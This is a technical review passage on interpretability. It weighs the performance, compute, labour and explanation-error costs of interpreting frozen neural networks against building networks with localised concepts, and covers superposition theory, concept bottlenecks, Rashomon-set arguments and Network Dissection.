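# Interpreting trained neural networks as they are, or building networks with localised concepts: what each costs in performance

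## Background: concepts, units, frozen networks and the kinds of cost

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can understand, how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Post-hoc interpretation uses outside tools to study a trained network without changing its weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Builders can instead make a network interpretable by design by training it under a constraint meant to make its inner workings readable, such as reserving a place in the network for each human concept.

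Researchers disagree about what such a constraint costs. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) held that readable models in many cases fail to reach reasonable predictive accuracy. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) denied that the trade-off has to arise in practice, and pointed instead to industry's habit of preferring off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and thinking about interpretability later. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) held that interpretable models perform on a par with black boxes. But *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) lists an "alignment tax" on networks whose internal variables have to match human concepts. These papers disagree partly because "cost" covers several different quantities, and partly because the result depends on which network is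 used for comparison.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple non-linear function, and outputs a new list. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in these lists are called activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

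A neuron is one position in such a list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for positions that the architecture makes special, typically by applying a non-linear function to each position separately. The main list passed from layer to layer in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has no such positions. "Unit" is a looser word for any addressable part, whether a neuron, a channel or a slot in a layer of concepts.

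A layer with n activations defines a space with n axes, and each input maps to a point in it. A direction in this space is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as twice neuron 5 minus neuron 9. Multiplying the point's coordinates by the direction's, entry by entry, and adding the products measures how far the point lies along that direction. Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every concept has its own direction W and the activations are a sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is the strength of one concept in the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, treat this picture as a useful approximation with known exceptions.

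In this report, a concept is a property a person can name, such as "striped" or "inside a quotation". Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any reusable piece of information in a network, including pieces that people have no name for. The difference matters for design because a builder who starts from a list of human concepts cannot reserve a place in the network for a concept nobody has thought of.

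### Three concepts in three neurons, then in two

Suppose one layer of an image network has to record whether a picture shows something striped, something red and something round. The simplest scheme uses three neurons, one for each concept. A red, round, unstriped object then produces the activations (0, 1, 1). The second neuron shows whether something red is present, and setting it to zero deletes "red" without changing the other two. Each concept has a localised representation, meaning that one unit or a few dedicated units encode it.

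Now take one neuron away. Three concepts still fit if their directions point to the corners of a triangle: (1, 0) for striped, (−0.5, 0.87) for red and (−0.5, −0.87) for round. Elhage and colleagues found triangles among the arrangements that small networks settled into during training. The next layer can measure the activations along each direction and set negative results to zero, which gives these readings:

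| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | "Striped" | "Red" | "Round" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Red | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Round | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Red and round | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a picture contains only one concept, the readings are perfect. With two, they drop to half strength, and a picture with all three gives the same readings as a picture with none. This loss is called interference. Storing more concepts than there are units by using overlapping directions is called superposition.

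Both neurons are now also polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. Setting neuron 1 to zero removes "striped", but it also cuts the reading for a red object from 1 to 0.75. "Red" now has a distributed representation, spread over both neurons.

Neurons can also become polysemantic without crowding. For example, three neurons can represent three concepts along perpendicular directions that are tilted away from the neuron axes. Each concept can then be read without interference from the others, even though every neuron responds to all three. Barez and colleagues therefore caution that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition.

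How much polysemantic neurons matter depends on what an explanation requires. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) borrow from the philosophy of biology the idea that explaining a mechanism means splitting it into sub-functions and assigning each to a part. They want the architecture to prevent polysemantic neurons, which block this assignment. The opposing view is that neurons need not each represent a single concept if tools can find the directions that do. The best-known such tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

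### Three options

Interpreting a frozen network leaves its weights unchanged, but the access required varies with the method. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, sorted methods by the information they use: some only compare the outputs for different inputs, some use gradients (the rate at which the output changes as the input changes), and some require all the weights. Researchers have to record a network's activations to look for concepts inside it, and alter those activations while the network runs to test whether a concept matters. People who can use a model only through its owner's interface often can't do either.

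This work requires ordinary inputs to run through the model. A probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the activations, also requires examples labelled for that property. A sparse autoencoder trains without labels, but a person or another model has to name its directions afterwards.

Conversion starts from trained weights and trains them further. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) modified attention, the step in a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. They added gates that can shut off the connection between any two positions, then trained the model to open as few gates as possible while keeping its prediction error below a target.

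This conversion required the full weights and a large body of text, but no concept labels. The text came from the public OpenWebText collection for the small language model GPT-2, and from Dolma, the original training dataset, for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo. Conversion produces a different network, whose performance must be measured again. Fewer connections are easier to trace, but they are not labelled with what they represent.

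Training a constrained network from scratch requires the most resources, including a complete dataset and the hardware for a full training run. The constraint must also be chosen before the run begins. It can be purely structural. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code, without concept labels, while keeping most of the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

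Other designs fix the meaning of units in advance, usually with a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts through which a prediction has to pass. The training data normally need labels for the concepts as well as for the answers, which takes a lot of work at the scale of a language model. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts for the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B and built an automatic annotator that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

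### Four costs

Any of these options can be expensive in four ways:

- Performance cost: lower accuracy on a task, or higher loss, than a comparable unconstrained network achieves.
- Compute cost: extra computation to train the network, to run it, or both.
- Labour cost: the work of labelling data and analysing the network, whether people or other models do it.
- Explanation error: the mismatch between an explanation and the computation that produced the output.

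Performance and compute are partly interchangeable. The OpenAI team estimates that its sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar capability. Given equal computation, the sparse models would perform worse. A report of "no loss in performance" therefore means little unless one knows how much computation the builders used.

Labour is easy to overlook because benchmark tables don't include it. Even in the sparse models, which were designed to be readable, working out each of three circuits (small groups of connected units that carry out one task) took roughly one researcher-day, and the team had chosen those three because they seemed simple.

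Interpreting a frozen network does not affect its performance, because the tools read its activations without changing them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, counted it as an advantage that opaque models can be interpreted after training "without sacrificing predictive performance". Unchanged performance does not guarantee that the explanations are right, and Lipton also warned that they can be plausible but misleading.

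In the two-neuron layer, a researcher who looks only at the pictures that activate neuron 1 most will see nothing but stripes and may wrongly label it the stripe neuron. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs offer a way to test such a label. An explanation implies that altering part of the network will change an output score by some amount Δ̂. The experimenter makes the alteration, measures the actual change Δ, and requires |Δ − Δ̂| to stay within a set tolerance. The same test works for the "red" reading. If neuron 1 responded only to stripes, switching it off would not change that reading, so Δ̂ = 0. The actual change is −0.25, so the explanation is wrong by a quarter of the full signal. The wrong label does not affect the network's performance.

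There are many ways to make the same mistake with larger networks. A probe can detect a property with perfect accuracy even if the model doesn't use it. Lipton noted that a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most affect an output, may look very different after a single pixel changes. A sparse autoencoder reproduces activations only approximately. Guide Labs builds constrained models, so it has an interest in stressing these faults. But Barez and colleagues, who mostly survey tools for frozen networks, report the same weakness in probes. They add that different attribution methods can explain the same prediction in substantially different ways.

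Explanations of constrained networks can also be incomplete. The Guide Labs paper gives the example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender, which researchers call leakage. The unit's stated effect on the output may be numerically exact even though its label is incomplete. Some designs also include a residual channel, a path around the named concepts for whatever they miss. An explanation in terms of concepts doesn't cover that channel's part of the prediction.

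### Loss, perplexity and the matched baseline

For classifiers, the performance cost is usually a difference in accuracy, in percentage points. Language models have so many acceptable continuations at each step that researchers measure cross-entropy loss instead. The model assigns a probability p to each possible next token, and over a text of N tokens the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

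the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A probability of 0.9 for the right token adds 0.11 to the sum, a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, and lower is better.

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, e^L, so an increase of d in the loss multiplies the perplexity by e^d. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Draye and colleagues report a loss of 3.48 for GPT-2 before conversion and set a target of 3.50 for the converted model, which is a 2 per cent rise in perplexity, from about 32.5 to 33.1. For OLMo the corresponding losses were 2.25 and 2.29, a 4 per cent rise in perplexity.

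Losses are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. The gap between 3.48 and 2.25 does not measure how far OLMo is ahead of GPT-2, because the two figures come from different datasets and passages of different lengths. The training method also matters. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens, and its loss is averaged over only the masked positions.

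A difference in loss or accuracy also has to be measured against a baseline. The fairest is a matched baseline, meaning an unconstrained network with the same data, compute and base architecture. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs used matched baselines in their scaling experiments, where they trained two kinds of language model both with and without a concept layer. Their comparison of Steerling-8B with other developers' open models was not matched. Steerling-8B came within roughly 10 per cent of those models' average benchmark score, but the other models used 2 to 16 times as much compute and different training data, so the concept layer could account for all, some or none of the gap.

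When two models are matched on one measure, the penalty for a constraint shows up in another. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the circuits of sparse and ordinary models with similar loss, so the penalty for sparsity could show up only in compute. In conversion studies, the natural baseline is the model before conversion. But the converted model has had more training, which may hide part of the performance lost in conversion. A stricter control would train the original for the same number of further steps without the constraint.

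### Kinds of study

The evidence comes from seven kinds of study, and few of them measure more than one or two of the costs.

| Kind of study | What researchers do | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Search a frozen network's activations for concepts | Which concepts are present and how the network stores them, but not whether it uses them |
| Substitution and intervention | Replace or alter activations and measure the effect on the output | How large the explanation error is, and whether a concept affects behaviour |
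| Paired comparison | Train classifiers with and without a layer of named concepts | The performance cost on one task |
| Graded | Increase a constraint step by step | How performance falls as units or circuits become more readable |
| Scaling | Repeat a matched comparison at several model sizes | Whether the cost grows or shrinks with size |
| Conversion | Retrain a finished network under a constraint | How much of the original performance survives |
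| Report from use | Describe how developers examine released models | Which approach is practical, though usually without a baseline |

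## Theory: whether giving each concept its own unit must cost accuracy

Giving each concept its own unit can lower accuracy for two reasons. The network may have fewer units than useful concepts, so some concepts get no unit, or the list of named concepts may omit something the prediction depends on. Short mathematical arguments show how both losses arise, but their size depends on the data. Cynthia Rudin and others argue that when a problem has many models of nearly equal accuracy, some of them are probably interpretable, so interpretability may not require a large loss of accuracy.

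### How concepts come to share units

Elhage and colleagues studied the shortage of units in a network small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of n concept strengths. Each strength is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into m activations, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. The output layer then reconstructs the list:

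x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix is the direction for concept i, and b is a list of adjustable offsets. Training minimises the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on concept i matters.

Without the ReLU, this loss behaves roughly like the sum of two terms:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)².

The first term shrinks as the network represents more concepts at full strength. The second term, interference, grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear network, interference always outweighs the gain from an extra concept, so the trained network represents only the m most important concepts.

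With a ReLU, if concept i alone is active at full strength, the interference term becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ·Wᵢ + bⱼ)². Negative overlaps then add no error, and a slightly negative offset cancels small positive ones. Most of the remaining error occurs when several concepts are active together. For independent concepts, the chance that two are active together falls with the square of their frequency, whereas the error from dropping a concept falls only in proportion to its frequency. Sharing units therefore becomes more favourable as concepts become rarer.

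The smallest case has two on/off concepts and one unit. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the theory, assigns the concepts the directions +1 and −1, so the activation is the first concept minus the second. The readout fails only when both concepts are active and cancel out. If each is active with probability p, the expected squared error is 2p². A local code, which reserves the unit for one concept and treats the other as always absent, has an error of p, which is worse whenever p is below one half. If the local code instead guesses the missing concept's average, its error falls to p(1 − p), and sharing the unit is better only when p is below one third. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 for sharing and 0.0475 for this local code.

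In the same example, a linear readout of the shared unit explains only half of each concept's variance, however rare the two concepts are. A poor score from a linear probe on a frozen network therefore doesn't prove that a concept is absent.

### Five concepts in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five concepts of differing importance with two units, and the solution changed in jumps as the concepts became rarer. When every concept was always active, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four concepts in two pairs, with the two concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

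Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their directions overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Corners two places apart overlap by −0.81, which the ReLU removes. When one concept is active alone, its two neighbours therefore each show a false reading of 0.31. For on/off concepts this is easy to repair: set every offset to −0.45 and lengthen the directions until their squared length is 1.45. The readout is then exact for any single concept, but not for pairs:

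| Active concepts | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 (two places apart) | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neighbours exaggerate each other. Concepts two places apart disappear and leave a false trace of the concept between them.

Suppose each concept is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When one concept is active, the probability that at least one of the other four is also active is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. Averaged over all inputs, including the many with no active concept, the shared code's total squared error is about 0.03. A strictly local code has room for only two of the five concepts. Even if it outputs the average for the other three, its error is 3 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.14, nearly five times as much. The shared code loses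 this advantage once each concept is active about a quarter of the time.

The pentagon has the least possible total squared overlap for five equally long directions in a plane. Shi and colleagues give the general limit that, for n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared overlaps add up to at least n(n − m)/m. For five directions in two dimensions, this minimum is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches.

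Larger layers leave much more room for sharing. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ReLU readout can identify which on/off concepts are active if their directions are spread evenly enough. When concepts switch on at random, this works with high probability for up to about m/log n active concepts. It is guaranteed to work for every combination only up to about √m active concepts. Both figures omit constant factors. A local code doesn't need such a guarantee because its concepts cannot interfere, but it can hold at most m concepts.

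The number of concepts that fit also depends on how rare they are. Elhage and colleagues give an upper bound on concepts per unit that is roughly proportional to 1/(p log(1/p)), where p is the probability that each concept is active. The bound is about 22 times higher for concepts active 0.1 per cent of the time than for those active 5 per cent of the time. Many concepts in language are far rarer, such as people with a modest public presence, who they guess appear less than once in a million tokens. A local network would have to drop most of these concepts or grow much larger. How much accuracy it would lose by dropping them depends on how useful they are in total, though each may matter very little by itself.

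### Fewer neurons or less computation

Computing with concepts takes a wider network than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute n outputs, each indicating whether a chosen pair of concepts is present. Storing n such outputs takes a width that grows only with log n, but a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any task in the family needs a width of about √(n log n). Sharing neurons between outputs therefore still takes fewer neurons than giving each output its own, but the saving is roughly quadratic rather than exponential.

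Training doesn't always find shared solutions, either. The survey describes an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 neurons had to apply ReLU separately to 100 rare inputs. When trained on squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and dropped the rest, which is close to a local solution even though training imposed no constraint. When the errors were instead raised to a higher power, which penalises large errors more, the network learned a shared code in which each input used 5 to 7 neurons.

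Polysemanticity may also serve no purpose in some neurons. The survey cites work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks wide enough to give every concept its own neuron. Several concepts can still end up sharing a neuron because of the random starting weights, and the training penalty can then keep them there. Separating them would not free up capacity, but it would not have to reduce accuracy.

These arguments are about the number of neurons, but developers mostly pay for computation. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their small networks by penalising large activations, which raised the loss. They expected that removing it from real models would hurt performance a lot if the number of neurons were fixed, but they were much less sure about models with a fixed compute budget. If a network could skip every inactive neuron, a shared neuron could be split into several dedicated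 ones that do the same work with the same amount of computation. Mixture-of-experts models already skip some of their neurons, because they divide them into blocks called experts and run only a few blocks for each input.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested this idea with small reconstruction networks. With the same total number of parameters, networks with more experts had less overlap between concepts. The ordinary network's loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower than the mixtures', although the gap closed as the number of experts grew. But the ordinary network had the advantage of more computation, since it used all 20 hidden dimensions for every input while the mixtures used four or five. The paper also calls a network "more monosemantic" when its concept directions overlap less. Less overlap makes concepts easier to separate, but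 it doesn't give each one its own unit, because the directions need not line up with single neurons.

Shi and colleagues describe a similar result by Kong and colleagues, who found that splitting neurons into sparser ones, with the number of non-zero weights held constant, raised accuracy on logical tasks and made the neurons less polysemantic. The capacity argument therefore shows only that giving each concept its own unit lowers accuracy when the number of units is fixed. When the amount of computation is fixed instead, it is unclear whether accuracy rises or falls. In practice, the answer may depend on hardware that runs dense networks much more efficiently than sparse ones.

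### Predicting through named concepts alone

A concept bottleneck can lose accuracy even with unlimited units. Let X be the input, C the concept values computed from it, and Y the answer. The lowest average log loss that any predictor can reach from X is the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. From the concepts alone it is H(Y|C). Because C is computed from X, knowing both is no better than knowing X, so H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). The smallest possible extra loss is therefore

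H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(Y;X|C),

the information that the input still carries about the answer once the concepts are known. This conditional mutual information is never negative.

For example, suppose two equally common bird species share every concept label, no other species has the same labels, and together they make up 10 per cent of the photographs in a dataset. Each photograph contains enough information to identify the species. From the concepts alone, a classifier's best prediction for these birds is 50:50, which adds one bit of loss per photograph, or 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) averaged over the whole dataset. The classifier misidentifies half of these birds, which lowers its accuracy by 5 percentage points. If one species were nine times as common as the other, the minimum increase in loss would fall to about 0.05 bits and the minimum drop in accuracy to 1 point.

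More training cannot remove this loss, but a better concept list can. Adding a single concept that differs between the two species, such as a ring around the eye, brings the loss to zero but requires more labelling. Barbiero and colleagues call Y "conditionally interpretable" if the remaining inputs give no further information about it once the concepts are known. Under that condition, the bottleneck causes no unavoidable loss of accuracy. Whether a particular list of human concepts meets the condition depends on the data and can't be determined from the definition alone.

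The bound compares ideal predictors, but a real unconstrained network falls short of its ideal, especially with little data. A bottleneck that makes learning easier could therefore match or beat that network. The bound also depends on the values that pass through the bottleneck. If these are scores such as 0.91 and 0.93 instead of yes or no, the decimals can distinguish species with identical concept labels, which is a form of leakage.

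A residual channel removes the bound in the open. Let R be extra information computed from X that goes straight to the final prediction. The minimum loss becomes I(Y;X|C,R), and the chain rule for information gives

I(Y;X|C) = I(Y;R|C) + I(Y;X|C,R).

The left side is the minimum loss with concepts alone. The last term is the loss that remains after adding the channel, so the reduction is I(Y;R|C), the information the channel adds about the answer beyond the concepts. In the bird example, one yes-or-no signal that separates the two species recovers the full 0.1 bit, which is also the part of the prediction that the named concepts don't explain.

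The channel may carry more than the information missing from the concepts. If R contains the entire input, a perfect predictor can ignore C, and changing a concept by hand may then have no effect on the answer. The ordinary prediction loss does not discourage this. Designers who want both accuracy and usable concepts have to restrict the channel or train the network to rely on the concepts first. The builders of Steerling-8B faced the same choice.

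### Many equally good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Part of the argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. If many different models are nearly tied for accuracy, the set is large and probably contains an interpretable model.

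*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simpler one within distance δ. If the Rashomon set is packed with as many non-overlapping balls of radius δ as will fit, each ball contains a simple model, so the set has at least as many simple models as balls. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses similar reasoning to prove that, under stated assumptions, some model from a simple class is about as accurate as the best model overall.

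The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of black boxes is strong for tables of named variables with noisy outcomes. One example is a set of credit histories from the scoring company FICO, where models use 23 variables to predict who will default. Rudin and colleagues report test accuracies of 72.2 per cent for an eight-layer neural network, 72.3 per cent for boosted decision trees and 73.8 per cent for an interpretable additive model. These differences are smaller than the variation between test samples. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72 per cent. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black boxes, and the organisers had not expected an interpretable model to do as well.

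Noise helps explain such ties. When the outcome is partly random, a complex model easily fits chance patterns in the training data, so analysts who check performance on new data move to simpler models. Rudin's work on electrical faults in New York shows that interpretability can also improve accuracy. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, but a readable model exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved accuracy by more than that.

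For large neural networks the argument is a conjecture, and Rudin stated it cautiously: "If this theory holds", interpretable models should turn up across many domains. Three of its conditions are doubtful there:

- Simple models must lie close to complex ones. If a task depends on more rare concepts than a local network has units, the capacity argument gives a reason to expect a gap.
- The margin must be wide enough. In the bird example, no model that uses only those concept labels can come within 1 percentage point of a perfect classifier, however many other good models exist. More data also make small differences in accuracy easier to detect, which breaks some of the ties.
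- A simple model must be readable. A short decision tree is readable because its variables already have names such as age or income. A short rule about individual pixels would not be.

*Interpretable machine learning* offers the rule of thumb that if several different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, the Rashomon set is probably large. They do on credit data but not on images, where, as Rudin acknowledges, deep networks clearly beat the older methods. The essay's evidence for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with learned examples, such as the head of a particular bird, and comes close to the accuracy of the networks it derives from. This supports the narrower claim that some readable designs exist among deep networks of similar accuracy, but it doesn't show that designs with one unit per concept are among them.

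An accurate interpretable model may also be hard to find, even if one exists. Finding the best short list of rules is hard, and listing a whole Rashomon set takes much more computation than fitting one model. The methods for tabular data in Rudin and colleagues usually take minutes. No comparable search exists for networks with billions of weights, so a builder has to guess a useful constraint and train the network under it.

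### Learning concepts without labels

Research on disentanglement tries to train networks whose units each follow one independent property of the data, such as an object's size or brightness. Learning human concepts this way without labels would avoid the expense of labelling. However, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee that a network's units will separate these properties.

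The simplest case takes two properties, size z₁ and brightness z₂, each following an independent bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define two new quantities:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A program that draws pictures from z₁ and z₂ can draw the same pictures, with the same probabilities, from u₁ and u₂ if it first undoes the mixing. The pictures alone therefore give no evidence for one description over the other. Yet u₁ increases with both size and brightness, so a unit that follows it can't serve as a brightness unit.

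Bell curves make the mixing easy to see, but the theorem covers any set of two or more independent properties with a continuous probability density. Any such set has infinitely many alternative descriptions in which every new quantity depends on every original property. To choose one description over the others, we need labels, or an assumption about the data or the network.

One such assumption is sparsity, meaning that only a few concepts are active at a time. A description that mixes sparse concepts needs more active units than one that separates them, so a training penalty on active units can favour separation. Shi and colleagues describe results showing that the true directions can be recovered under particular models of the data, including one result for a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They also describe an analysis by Cui and colleagues in which the best solutions for a sparse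 autoencoder match the true directions only when activity is extremely sparse. Accurate reconstruction therefore does not by itself show that a method has found the right directions.

A structural constraint can therefore give a network built to be readable simple units that don't correspond to human concepts. A builder who needs a particular concept has to supply labels or check afterwards what each unit represents. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder trained on a frozen network may find consistent, useful directions that still divide the activations differently from how people would, or how the network itself does.

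However, researchers with a frozen network can do more than observe its activations. They can choose new inputs, read the weights and change activations to see what happens. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply to that extra access. The survey cites a result by Liu showing that, for one class of functions, overlapping directions can be recovered by querying the function at chosen inputs.

Elhage and colleagues suggested a separate reason why disentanglement is hard. Much disentanglement research assumes that data has a small number of important properties, but real data may depend on a huge number of rare ones. If so, even perfect labels for size, lighting and rotation would leave most of the properties the network uses without their own units.

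### From bounds to experiments

Predicting a loss from the capacity argument would require knowing a real network's concepts, how often each is active, which ones occur together and how much each contributes. Elhage and colleagues proposed estimating some of this indirectly, by training networks of different sizes and recording how loss and neuron activity change. They left open whether superposition declines with size. A larger network has more units, but it may also learn additional rare concepts.

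The accuracy lost to the bottleneck is easier to estimate. Researchers can train one predictor on the inputs and another on the concepts, then compare their losses on new data. The difference reflects both missing information and imperfect training, and the bound covers only the missing information. Separating the two takes further runs, for example with a longer concept list or a residual channel of known size. Testing the Rashomon argument instead requires training the readable network, measuring it against a matched baseline and counting the computation spent on finding it.

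## Observational studies: finding concepts in networks left unchanged

Observational studies search a frozen network's activations for concepts, so their costs are labour, computation and explanation error. Researchers mainly use four methods:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Newly trained part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Images with labelled regions | None | A concept label for each unit that matches one |
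| Linear probe | Examples labelled for one property | A linear classifier | An accuracy and a direction |
| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | Examples of a concept and random examples | A linear classifier | How often the concept's direction raises an output |
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | Unlabelled inputs | An encoder and a decoder | A large dictionary of directions to name afterwards |

In the earliest studies, researchers inspected neurons by hand. Barez and colleagues recount that in 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, and found edge detectors in the early layers and more complex patterns in deeper ones. By 2016 other groups had found neurons in language networks that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to have such neurons. Ordinary training can therefore localise some concepts, but we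 can't tell how many from a few chosen examples.

### Matching units to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored every unit instead of relying on chosen examples. They merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden, whose labels show where each concept appears, usually pixel by pixel. The concepts range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes.

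In an image network of this kind, a unit is a channel. It applies the same filter across the picture and outputs a coarse map, with one activation per location. Network Dissection labels a unit in four steps:

1. Run every image through the frozen network and record the unit's maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5 per cent of the unit's activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labels and mark the area above the threshold.
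4. Compare the marked area with the labelled area of each of 1,197 concepts.

The score is the area that is both marked and labelled, divided by the area that is marked, labelled or both, with each area summed over the whole dataset. A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and is named after the concept with that score.

This threshold is low, since an overlap of 8 per cent is enough when the marked and labelled areas are equally large. But the method rules out high scores for common concepts. A unit marks only about 0.5 per cent of the total area, so if a concept covers 5 per cent, even a unit that marks nothing outside it scores at most about 0.1. Changing the threshold altered the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. A unit can also pass the threshold for several concepts, and the method keeps only the best match, so a "detector" may still be polysemantic.

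Bau and colleagues had human raters check the automatic labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The raters agreed on a description for 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer. For these units, they accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37 per cent of the automatic labels, partly because Broden has few suitable names for simple colours and textures.

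### Rotating a layer

A unit with a recognisable meaning isn't necessarily special. If concepts lay along most directions in the space of activations, random combinations of units would look just as meaningful as single units. An earlier study of image networks had reported no difference between the two.

Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256-unit layer at random. Each rotated unit is a weighted mixture of all the original ones, like the tilted directions in the three-neuron example. If f(x) is the original list of activations and Q is the rotation, the new list is Qf(x). The rest of the network can undo the rotation exactly by applying Qᵀ, so the predictions stay the same.

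The full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80 per cent, and smaller rotations reduced it less. Ordinary training had therefore aligned concepts with single units far more than chance would, even though it was not designed to.

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended account of the work, found a significant drop in two more networks. It also tested whether later layers could learn from rotated activations. The researchers froze the lower layers of an AlexNet with 50.3 per cent accuracy and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9 per cent with the original activations and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones.

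In this network, then, having concepts on single units made almost no difference to accuracy. But the rotation only redescribes what the layer already contains, whereas building a network to give every concept its own unit may change what the layer can contain. The result therefore doesn't show that such a network could be built without losing accuracy.

Training choices changed localisation more than they changed accuracy. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but greatly reduced the number of detectors. In another experiment, Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and removed the fully connected layers after it. Many more concepts gained detectors, while accuracy fell by 0.5 percentage points. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few concepts. This fits the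 argument that localisation needs enough units, but suggests that adding units alone increases it only up to a point.

The training task also affected which concepts the units detected. A network trained to add colour to grey pictures developed almost no colour detectors, because its inputs had no colour. Someone who needs a particular concept may therefore not find a unit for it in a network trained for something else.

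### Linear probes

A linear probe looks for a concept in a whole layer instead of in one unit. The researcher labels a set of inputs, for instance by whether each word is a noun, and records the layer's activations h for each. Training then adjusts the weights w and the offset b of a small classifier,

p = σ(w·h + b),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the probe predicts the labels of new inputs well, the property is linearly readable from the layer, and w gives a direction for it.

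According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length from a layer. In 2019, Dalvi and colleagues used a probe's weights to identify individual neurons that encoded a concept.

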